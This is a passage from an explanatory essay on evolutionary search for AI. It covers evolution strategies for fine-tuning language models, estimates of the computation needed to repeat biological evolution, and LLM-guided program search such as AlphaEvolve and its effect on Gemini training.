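Here α is the step size, and Z is the number of standard deviations by which a copy beat the average. In the earlier example with the hidden number 7, suppose the current guess is 2 and the noise is +1 for one copy and −1 for the other. The copies are 3 and 1, with squared errors of 16 and 36, so their Z values are +1 and −1. If α is 1, the two terms add up to 2, half of that is 1, and the method moves the guess to 3, closer to 7, without calculating a slope.

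Qiu and colleagues tried this on seven language models with between half a billion and eight billion weights, using a population of only 30. The models had to solve Countdown problems, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, a model can reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two standard kinds of reinforcement learning that sample answers from a model and use gradients to make the rewarded answers more likely. The table gives the percentage of problems that some of the models solved.

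| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO (groups of 30) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO. Every method used the same number of trial answers, but in most cases evolution strategies needed less than a fifth of them to match the final accuracy of reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO also had their settings tuned separately for each model, while evolution strategies used the same settings for all of them.

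These results are striking for a method that many researchers had dismissed, but Countdown is a narrow task. They also do not show that evolution strategies can beat the ideal gradient described above, because the comparison was with reinforcement learning, which is a weaker baseline. The correctness of an answer does not change smoothly with the weights, so PPO and GRPO have to estimate the useful direction from sampled answers, and their estimates are noisy too.

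### Why thirty copies were enough

A population of 30 is very small by earlier standards. Qiu and colleagues say previous work used 10,000 or more copies on much smaller networks, though *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest population in the best-known of those studies, from 2017, as 1,440. Even if the lower figure is right, theory would suggest that a network with billions of weights needs far more than 30 copies.

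Part of the explanation may be that fine-tuning needs fewer independent changes than the number of weights suggests. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of combinations of weights could work as well as adjusting all of them. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) argues that models good at particular tasks lie densely around the weights of a pretrained model. If so, a random change to a pretrained model has a reasonable chance of improving it at some task.

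Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, offer a fuller explanation. They come from the same laboratory as Qiu. Their model of the method splits each update into movement in the useful direction and movement in irrelevant ones. Leaving out noise in the scores, the expected gain is roughly:

gain per update ≈ α × slope − (α² × curvature) / 2N

"Curvature" here means how sharply performance falls as the weights move away from their current values, added up over all directions. The population size N appears only in the second term, so testing more copies reduces the harm from irrelevant movement but doesn't increase the useful movement. Once that harm is small, testing more copies gains almost nothing.

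For seven billion weights and 30 copies, the irrelevant movement in each update is about 15,000 times as large as the useful movement. With 120 copies, it is still more than 7,000 times as large. Each update is therefore a very poor estimate of the gradient, but the method still works because a pretrained language model's performance barely changes when its weights move in most random directions. When Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a model on small Sudoku puzzles, the improvement per update rose with the population and levelled off at around 30 copies.

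They also found that every copy could be worse than the original while the original kept improving. In the hidden-number example, suppose the guess is now 6.6, with a squared error of 0.16, and the noise is again +1 and −1. The copies, 7.6 and 5.6, are both worse, with errors of 0.36 and 1.96. But 7.6 has the smaller error of the two, and moving the guess 0.2 toward it gives 6.8, with an error of only 0.04. A search that accepted only better copies would have rejected both and stayed at 6.6.

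Smaller noise produced more copies that beat the original but slowed training. Tiny changes to the model's weights make its score fluctuate slightly, which hides the differences between good and bad directions unless the copies are far enough apart.

In another test, Dailey and colleagues picked the best of the 30 copies and moved the original a short way towards it. The model improved, but clearly less than when they used all 30 scores. This result bears on the claim that each trial returns little information. Choosing the best of 30 gives at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits and ignores how badly the other 29 did, whereas evolution strategies also use the bad scores.

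The number of copies that a search needs also depends on its evaluator. Comparing two copies is uninformative if they get the same score, and ties are less common when the evaluator uses more questions. If each copy independently has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, the two tie 68 per cent of the time on one question but only about 7 per cent of the time on 100. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with only two copies on models of up to seven billion weights, though they don't claim that two are always enough. They had to leave out the usual rescaling of scores, because it made training with two copies fail or get worse.

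Testing even a small population can take a lot of computation. The Sudoku run tested 30 copies in each of 500 rounds, and each copy answered 800 problems, for a total of 15,000 copies and 12 million answers. But each answer only requires running the model, which takes much less memory than calculating gradients, and separate computers can test separate copies.

The irrelevant movement may do harm that scores on the target task don't measure. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that weights drift during this kind of fine-tuning almost exactly as far as a random walk would take them. Abdi and colleagues argued in another 2026 paper that evolution strategies make language models forget what they learned earlier. If this happens generally, it would be a serious problem for a seed AI, which has to keep its old abilities while it adds new ones.

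### Larger populations and training from scratch

Testing thousands of different copies at once is difficult because each has its own noise for every weight. EGGROLL, a method developed by Sarkar and colleagues, makes this easier by building the noise from much shorter lists of random numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it can generate noise for all of the almost 17 million weights by multiplying two lists of 4,096 numbers. The computer does most of the calculation once for all the copies and adds a small correction for each. With large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies.

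Such simple noise explores fewer directions in each copy, but the loss seems small. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that it adds only 0.098 per cent to the random error of the update for a layer of that width, at least where performance changes roughly in a straight line. They also cut the tests per random direction from two to one. In fourteen comparisons with equal training time, on models of up to 14 billion weights, their version did better in eleven and significantly worse in none.

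Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on Countdown, using the 1.5-billion-weight model RWKV-7. Given the same amount of time on one graphics processor, EGGROLL reached 35 per cent accuracy and GRPO 23 per cent. The choice of model probably helped EGGROLL. RWKV needs little memory for each answer it generates, so the processor could run 1,024 answers at once under EGGROLL but only 64 under GRPO. On Qwen models, which have a more common design, the two methods performed about equally well.

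They also fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight RWKV model for 12 hours on 32 processors. Its accuracy rose from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and from 7 to 33 per cent on the 2025 edition. On HMMT, another competition, it rose only from 11 to 13 per cent. GRPO needed too much memory to run in this setting, so these figures show that evolution strategies can improve a model of this size, but not that they do so better than GRPO.

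All of these fine-tuning experiments started from models that gradient descent had already trained on huge amounts of text. That training had done most of the optimization and produced weights that tolerate a lot of random change. An evolutionary search that starts from random weights doesn't have this advantage.

Sarkar and colleagues also tested this case, using populations from 2 to 1,048,576 to train a small network to predict text one character at a time. The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per character, slightly better than the 3.58 of a network of similar size that they trained with gradients on the same amount of data per step. But the evolutionary run took about 180 times as many processor-hours. The comparison isn't exact, since the two networks had different designs and the gradient-trained one used a very basic form of gradient descent. The gap in computation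 would probably be larger with a well-tuned form. The population of two, which can be enough for fine-tuning, did much worse than the large populations.

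## How much computation would it take to repeat biological evolution?

Biological evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence, and it started without brains, whereas a search that fine-tunes a language model starts from a network that already works. People estimating how much computation it would take to evolve an AI from scratch therefore usually begin with how much it would take to repeat evolution. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10^20 or more, mostly because they disagree about which parts of natural history a computer would have to copy.

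### From evolution to engineering

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that flying was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar argument about intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke the reasoning into steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
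2. If so, human intelligence is not extraordinarily hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is not extraordinarily hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably manage it before long.
5. So engineers will probably build a human-level AI before long.

They call this the argument from problem difficulty. It leaves the engineers free to use any method. They also describe an "argument from evolutionary algorithms", which keeps steps 1 and 2 but replaces step 3 with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat as much search as natural selection did. That claim depends on a quantity one can at least try to estimate, whereas step 3 depends on how good engineers are.

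### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

Step 2 doesn't follow from the fact that evolution produced people on a single planet. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. They would see the same thing whether intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000. This is an observation selection effect, like trying to learn how hard it is to win a lottery by interviewing only winners.

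The effect doesn't apply to everything that evolved. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could have existed without bats, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live in a world without it. The existence of sonar is therefore evidence that it is not too hard to evolve.

The right discount for step 2 depends on a dispute about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from the people who exist. Everyone is in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred after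 tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for worlds with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn which rooms you could be in, so once you learn that, heads and tails are equally likely.

If the self-indication assumption is right, step 2 is almost certainly true. A universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers like the ones on Earth, so the existence of observers on Earth favours such a universe by a factor of up to 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts this should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if the other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. They admit that such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable.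 The assumption also makes it certain that infinitely many observers exist, provided that one gives the idea any chance at all beforehand. For both reasons, it seems unwise to rely heavily on the assumption.

### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that people evolved is not evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, but other facts about natural history are. People were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors but not in other lineages, so whether it also evolved there can help show how hard it was.

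The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, but octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows separated from those of people about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Getting from a worm to a tool-using animal therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

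This evidence has two gaps. First, all of these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and the worm may have had some lucky feature that made its nervous system easy to build on. Second, no other animal has independently reached the human level. Octopus brains might work in a way that can't be extended that far, just as improving a chess program's chess can't turn it into a general intelligence. The absence of a second human-level species is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because people wiped out the other hominids and took over the niche of dominant tool-user.

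The timing of human evolution is also evidence that intelligence is not very easy to evolve. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for about 1.1 billion more. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, people should have found themselves on a much younger planet.

It also limits how many lucky breaks there can have been. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Among planets that complete them all within 5.6 billion years, the share that finish within the first 4.5 billion is therefore:

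(4.5 / 5.6)^n

If intelligence was going to evolve while Earth was habitable, the chance of it evolving as early as it did is about 80 per cent with one hard step, 22 per cent with seven, 1 per cent with twenty, and 3 in ten billion with a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, and at most one since the human line split from that of chimpanzees. Ordinary evolution must have produced everything else. But the formula limits only the number of hard steps, and a single one could be hard enough to fail on nearly every planet. Some of the most likely candidates, such as the origin of life, don't matter to engineers because they already have computers to work with.

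### Counting neurons

If evolution was not extraordinarily lucky, the next problem is how much computation it would take to repeat it. Testing an evolving mind means running it, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of organisms. They started with 10^19 insects and gave each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is a high estimate, since many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiplied by ten to include all other animals.

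Computation is measured here in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The simplest models of a neuron take about 1,000 FLOP per second of simulated time, and a realistic model of its electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. More detailed models can take 10,000 times as many as the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons as single units can take 1,000 times fewer than the simplest neuron models. Evolution ran for about a billion years after nervous systems appeared, and Shulman and Bostrom considered repeating that process in one year.

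"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates that repeating evolution would take a computer running at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second for a year. The upper figure follows from the paper's assumptions, but the lower one doesn't. Simulating 10^25 neurons at one FLOP per second each, with a billion years of evolution compressed into one year, takes 10^34 FLOP per second, a thousand times the paper's lower figure. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate adds 15 orders of magnitude, just about enough to reach 10^31. Reaching 10^34 would take another 20 years.

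Shulman and Bostrom thought that engineers could evolve intelligence with much less computation than it would take to repeat biological evolution. Natural selection often works against intelligence, since a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of the selection acts on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that keep evolving, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. A programmer could avoid all of this. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation this would save, but suggested that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

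### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her estimates of the necessary computation on several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor gives the highest estimate. For this anchor, she assumed that engineers search about as efficiently as natural selection, starting from something like a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells.

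Most animals throughout history have been tiny, so Cotra took the nematode, a very small worm, as the typical ancestor. She assumed that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time and that each one's brain performed about 10,000 FLOP per second. The table compares her calculation with the lower and upper ends of Shulman and Bostrom's, using the corrected figure for the lower end.

| | Shulman and Bostrom, simplest neurons | Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | Cotra |
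|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at any time | 10^25 neurons | 10^25 neurons | 10^21 animals |
| FLOP per second for each | 1 | 10^10 | 10^4 |
| Time in seconds | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^51 | 10^41 |

The totals differ almost entirely because of how much detail each simulated neuron includes. Cotra reaches 10^41 by assuming that very little detail is enough. If evolving intelligence depends on chemistry inside the neuron that the simple models leave out, the computation required could be billions of times greater.

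Cotra doubted that the evolution anchor was the best one. She thought engineers could improve on natural selection fairly easily, for example with smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. She still left the figure at 10^41, partly to allow for computation she had not counted, such as simulating the DNA of early animals. She also gave about a 10 per cent chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computation than the anchor's estimate.

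Her figure for a human lifetime is about 10^24 FLOP, which assumes a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years. The estimate for evolution is 10^17 times as large. If both figures are roughly right, nearly all of the computation went into finding a brain that could learn, rather than the learning itself.

### Simulating the world as well

These totals cover only brains. Evolution tested those brains in the natural world, but a computer would also have to simulate an environment for them. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects several attempts to include this extra computation.

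The least demanding proposals for simulating the environment barely change the total. The blogger Nuño Sempere suggested the video game Minecraft and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere as points of comparison. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for either one throughout evolutionary history would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. But a computer running Minecraft supports only a handful of players, while the simulated environment would have to support 10^21 worms. If every worm needed its own computer, the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The computation needed for the environment therefore depends heavily on how many animals can share one simulation and how much of it each animal notices.

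*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes much further and counts atoms instead of neurons, at one FLOP per second each. It argues that neurons shouldn't be singled out, because natural selection acts on DNA, and an animal's heart and surroundings affect its survival just as its brain does. The calculation assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of a million for other life and the environment, and 10^16 seconds. The product is 10^60 FLOP, but the essay gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is a typo.

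The point about DNA is correct, but 10^60 is the computation needed to copy a planet, and a search for intelligence may need only a small part of that. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the best place to evolve intelligence would be the closest imitation of nature. They expected an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning to work better than a savannah full of predators. Nobody has tested this at close to the necessary scale. They also considered avoiding simulation by giving the evolving minds robot bodies in the real world, but the robots would have to live at normal speed, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

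Ege Erdil, another critic, estimated the total from the energy that reaches the Earth. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Even at the temperature of outer space, the Earth's yearly energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules would allow at most about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then greatly reduced this figure because the Earth is warmer than space, living things are far from perfectly efficient, most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution, and one FLOP takes many erasures. His final estimate was 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 in a billion years.

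Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of the human body and got 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. They call this an upper bound because most living things probably process information less efficiently than people do. The bound applies to the computation evolution performed, but not to the computation a computer would need to imitate it. As they acknowledge, simulating a physical process can take far more energy than the process itself. For example, accurately simulating the air around a falling leaf takes a great deal of energy, even though the fall itself uses almost none.

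### Paying for luck

All of these figures describe a planet where intelligence did evolve. If it fails to evolve on most planets, a single rerun of evolution would probably fail too, and the estimate should include the computation for more attempts. Erdil estimated this correction from Robin Hanson's model of expanding alien civilisations. In the model's median case, one such civilisation arises for every 10^20 planets, after about six hard steps.

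Simulating 10^20 planets side by side would add 20 orders of magnitude to the computation required, but Erdil put the correction at no more than six. It can be so much smaller because, under the rule for hard steps, the chance of success with six steps grows roughly as the sixth power of time. Running a single simulation about 2,000 times as long therefore raises the chance by a factor of 10^20. With only three steps, the simulation would have to run about five million times as long.

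Erdil also argued that no correction may be needed. Hard steps in Hanson's model come about 300 million years apart on average, so the most recent one was probably long ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the last ten million years, evolution probably produced them without extraordinary luck. But this assumes that nothing essential came earlier. If the basic design of the neuron was a hard step, for example, an evolutionary search that starts without neurons would have to repeat it.

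### Comparison with real training runs

In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model Grok 4, the largest published estimate for a training run at the time. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is about 2 × 10^14 times that amount. Later models may well have used more than Grok 4.

If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would make up this difference in a little over 20 years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, gives a slower growth rate of 3.6 times a year, based on Epoch AI's data. At that rate, they would take about 26 years.

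Neither rate can plausibly last that long. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, so it would be only about 250 times cheaper after 20 years. Nearly all of the remaining factor, close to 10^12, would have to come from spending more money. Even if today's largest training run cost a million dollars, a run 10^12 times as expensive would cost thousands of times the world's yearly economic output.

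Energy is just as serious an obstacle. In Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield estimated that simulating and testing one creature with a brain as complex as a person's might take 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). He multiplied this by a million to cover the many creatures, generations, species and failed attempts that evolution would involve, and called that factor very optimistic. The total of 100,000 exajoules would supply the world for about 200 years at the 2010 rate of energy use.

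His factor of a million is a guess, and the result is low compared with Cotra's. A modern AI processor can perform roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule at its best, so 100,000 exajoules is enough for about 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would use the world's energy supply for about 190 million years. Chips would have to be millions of times more efficient before this became even remotely feasible.

### Evolution as an upper bound

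Nobody is going to repeat evolution on a computer in the way these estimates describe, so the argument from evolutionary algorithms fails unless someone finds a search method that needs far less computation. The argument from problem difficulty still holds because it does not require engineers to copy evolution.

Shulman treats evolution as an upper bound on how difficult intelligence is to produce. Evolution works through small random changes to existing designs. People have less time and fewer resources, but they can use theory, plan ahead and skip steps that don't work. They have made fire, supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors, all of which are hard for evolution to produce. If planning makes the search much faster, intelligence should be much easier to engineer than it was to evolve.

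The inference assumes that evolution's success was not a fluke. The octopuses and the timing of human evolution support this assumption but don't prove it. The inference also assumes that the advantages of planning carry over to designing intelligence. But engineers built reactors after physicists had worked out a theory of the atom, and they have no theory of intelligence nearly as good. Evolution has also made many things that engineers still can't, such as a machine that grows itself from an egg. Shulman accepts that the speed-up may vary from one problem to another. Engineers who plan ahead also still need an informative evaluator.

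The upper bound of 10^41 FLOP is far more computation than engineers have, so it does not by itself show that they will succeed. They would need to search about 2 × 10^14 times more efficiently than evolution did to manage with the computation that trained Grok 4. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that engineers might save between 5 and 25 orders of magnitude, so their estimate doesn't settle whether saving 14 is realistic.

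They also warned that confidence in engineers needs grounds other than evolution. Someone who is already sure that AI researchers can solve extremely hard problems doesn't need the evolutionary argument, and someone who doubts it has no reason to accept step 3. Progress since 2020 gives the optimists some support. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s, now looks too late, mainly because training methods became about three times more efficient each year, when she had expected about 1.3 times. Language models have also become very capable using a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used. But they learned from text that people wrote, so they began with the products of an intelligence that had already evolved.

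## What changes when a language model proposes the mutations?

A language model reads the current program and its test results before it writes a variant, so fewer of the candidates are hopeless than with blind mutation. Google has used this kind of search, with its Gemini language models proposing the mutations, to speed up the training of Gemini models.

### From random edits to informed ones

Genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, is much older than language models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) credits the method with successes in scheduling and in symbolic regression (finding a formula that fits a set of data). But people had to write the rules for changing and combining programs by hand, and such rules can easily miss what matters in a particular field.

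A language model replaces these rules with what it has learned from a huge amount of code about which changes tend to help and which go together. Suppose a program needs one particular line, which random editing would produce once in a million tries and a model once in ten. Picking the line out of a million candidates takes about 20 bits of selection, and picking it out of ten takes about 3.3. The other 16.6 bits come from the model's training, so the limit on how much information selection can supply matters much less.

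A model can also make several changes at once, so it could write all four of the changes that the earlier program needed together in one reply. The prompts for AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system, can include an explicit instruction that if the model uses a new setting in one place, it should also add that setting where the program defines the others.

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues used a language model to guide the evolution of programs that control simulated robots. FunSearch followed in 2023. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of a later system, describes FunSearch as the first demonstration that code from language models could help discover something new and provably correct about an open scientific problem. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. It used millions of samples from small language models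 and gained nothing from larger ones.

### One round of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve can change whole files of code, hundreds of lines long. Its user supplies a working program, however crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator. One test problem is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The evaluator runs the evolved program, checks that the circles fit, and returns the sum of the radii. Each round then has five steps:

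1. The archive supplies one program to improve and several others as inspiration. Its design borrows from methods that keep separate populations and preserve good programs of different kinds, so the current leader doesn't crowd out everything else.
2. The software builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and outputs, and any background material from the user, such as equations or research papers.
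3. A Gemini model replies with passages of code to find and new code to put in their place. In the 2025 version, the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick proposals and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
4. The software applies the change and runs the evaluator. It can give easy tests first, so that bad programs fail cheaply. One evaluation may take around 100 hours of computing time, spread over many machines.
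5. The new program goes into the archive with its scores, and later rounds may use it as a parent.

Many rounds run in parallel. The weights of the Gemini models do not change during a search, so the search accumulates better programs without making the models that propose them more capable.

### AlphaEvolve's results

Novikov's team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Many of the gains were tiny. The best upper bound for Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, the number of spheres known to fit around a central one rose from 592 to 593.

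The most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's method of 1969 needs 49. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but Strassen's is useful because it works recursively on larger matrices, and those methods don't. Fifteen mutations produced the program that found the new method.

Four other projects concerned Google's own computers. One of them involved training Gemini, which requires a great deal of matrix multiplication. A kernel (a small program that performs one operation efficiently on a chip) does this multiplication by splitting each matrix into tiles, and AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile sizes. Novikov's team used half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than it was with the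 rule experts had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so a 1 per cent saving in total training time implies that the kernel used about 5 per cent of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5 per cent.

The second project dealt with computers that run out of one resource while another lies idle. For example, a machine with no free memory can't accept more jobs, even if half its processors have nothing to do. AlphaEvolve improved the function that ranks machines for each new job:

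score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A job that takes half of each scores −3. One that takes 10 per cent of the processing power and 90 per cent of the memory scores about −10, because it would leave too little memory for other jobs to use the remaining processing power. This function recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing resources across Google's data centres, compared with the function Google was already using. Google tested it in a simulator first, and measurements after deployment agreed with the simulation.

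AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel, part of the code that runs trained models, by 32 per cent for one type of model. In the fourth project, it removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming TPU, Google's AI chip, but other design tools independently found the same saving.

Google DeepMind's update a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. It also reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Other companies have similar systems. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that its kernels ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads and took hours instead of weeks to develop.

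All of these are the companies' own figures, and outsiders can't repeat the Gemini measurements without access to its training code. Google's paper and announcement from 2025 give the same figures of 23, 1 and 0.7 per cent, but the kernel search replaced several months of engineering time according to the paper and weeks according to the announcement.

### What a 1 per cent saving adds to the loop

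A 1 per cent cut in training time is valuable to Google, but it's a very small step in a self-improvement loop. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of that size. The efficiency of training language models has recently tripled about every year, and at that rate ordinary research gains 1 per cent in a little over three days.

The question for recursive self-improvement is whether this saving leads to others. Suppose Google used all the computing power it saved for further searches, and 1 per cent more computing power yielded 1 per cent more savings. A first saving of 1 per cent would then lead to another of 0.01 per cent, and the total would never exceed about 1.01 per cent. For the process to keep going, each saving would have to lead to another of the same size, a hundred times as large as in this example.

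This calculation leaves out the engineers' time. If a search does in days what took specialists months, they can work on something else, and the same method can be used on hundreds of other components. That could easily matter more than the 1 per cent saving. The calculation also treats the saving as extra computing power for the same model. A more capable model would propose better mutations, and AlphaEvolve performs better with better models. But faster training only makes the next model cheaper, or slightly larger for the same price. So far, AlphaEvolve's contribution looks more like weak self-improvement than strong.

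### How many trials the searches need

Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch typically needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. These are general figures for different problems, and AlphaEvolve used much more capable models and richer prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from a better search.

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, rejects near-copies of earlier programs before testing them and learns which of several language models produces the biggest improvements. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) reported in *ShinkaEvolve* that the system beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing with only 150 samples.

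That figure comes from a run with hints in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's prompt gave the best known result, suggested placing circles at the corners and edges, and named a suitable optimisation routine. The winning program used both suggestions. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran the system three times with this prompt and three times with a minimal one. It found the same packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one without them.

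The table includes two simple methods that Gideoni's team tested and one from Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*.

| Method | Sum of the radii | Programs tried, or budget |
|---|---|---|
| Best known before AlphaEvolve | 2.6340 | |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 | typically thousands |
| ShinkaEvolve, with expert hints | 2.63598 | 150 |
| Random sampling | 2.632 | $20 |
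| Conditioned sampling | 2.63590 | $20 |
| Hill Sampling | 2.63598 | 7,168 |

Hill Sampling tried almost 50 times as many programs as ShinkaEvolve, but it used a fairly small open model and took under five hours on eight processors. So the number of trials is a poor measure of how much computing a search takes when the models differ this much.

### Does the evolutionary part add anything?

If a search succeeds mainly because of the language model, asking the model the same question many times and keeping the best answer might do just as well. AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al.) and ShinkaEvolve (Lange et al.) both tested this and found that it did worse. AlphaEvolve gave the model the same starting program every time, and the results were clearly poorer on matrix multiplication and on the sphere problem. ShinkaEvolve found that always building on the best program worked well at first but soon stalled.

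Later comparisons are less favourable to evolution. Gideoni's team, which included a researcher from Sakana AI, tested ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each. Random sampling has the model write programs from scratch and keeps the best. Conditioned sampling has the model write a batch, shows it a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, and has it write another batch. Neither method chooses parents by their scores. Even so, random sampling equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling on six. On ten programming contests with a limit of 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

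Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem because the experiments were expensive, and it used cheaper models for some proposals. The budgets were also small. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres, far more than the 438 that both simple methods found and ShinkaEvolve's 402, but it probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold with larger budgets, and cite a later study of mathematical proofs in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

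How people posed the problem mattered more than which method they used. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve and the three other methods had all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni's team rewrote the problem to let the programs search a larger class of functions, the three methods they tested all reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large.

Hill Sampling suggests that selection helps but that an archive may be unnecessary. In each round, the model writes up to 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. This is still evolutionary search, but with a single parent. On the circles, it beat repeated sampling with the same number of model replies. On the Erdős problem, it improved on AlphaEvolve's bound in 12 hours, although another recent system has done better. On a third problem, about sums and differences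 of sets, it fell well short of AlphaEvolve, and no method that Beck's team tried was significantly better than the others.

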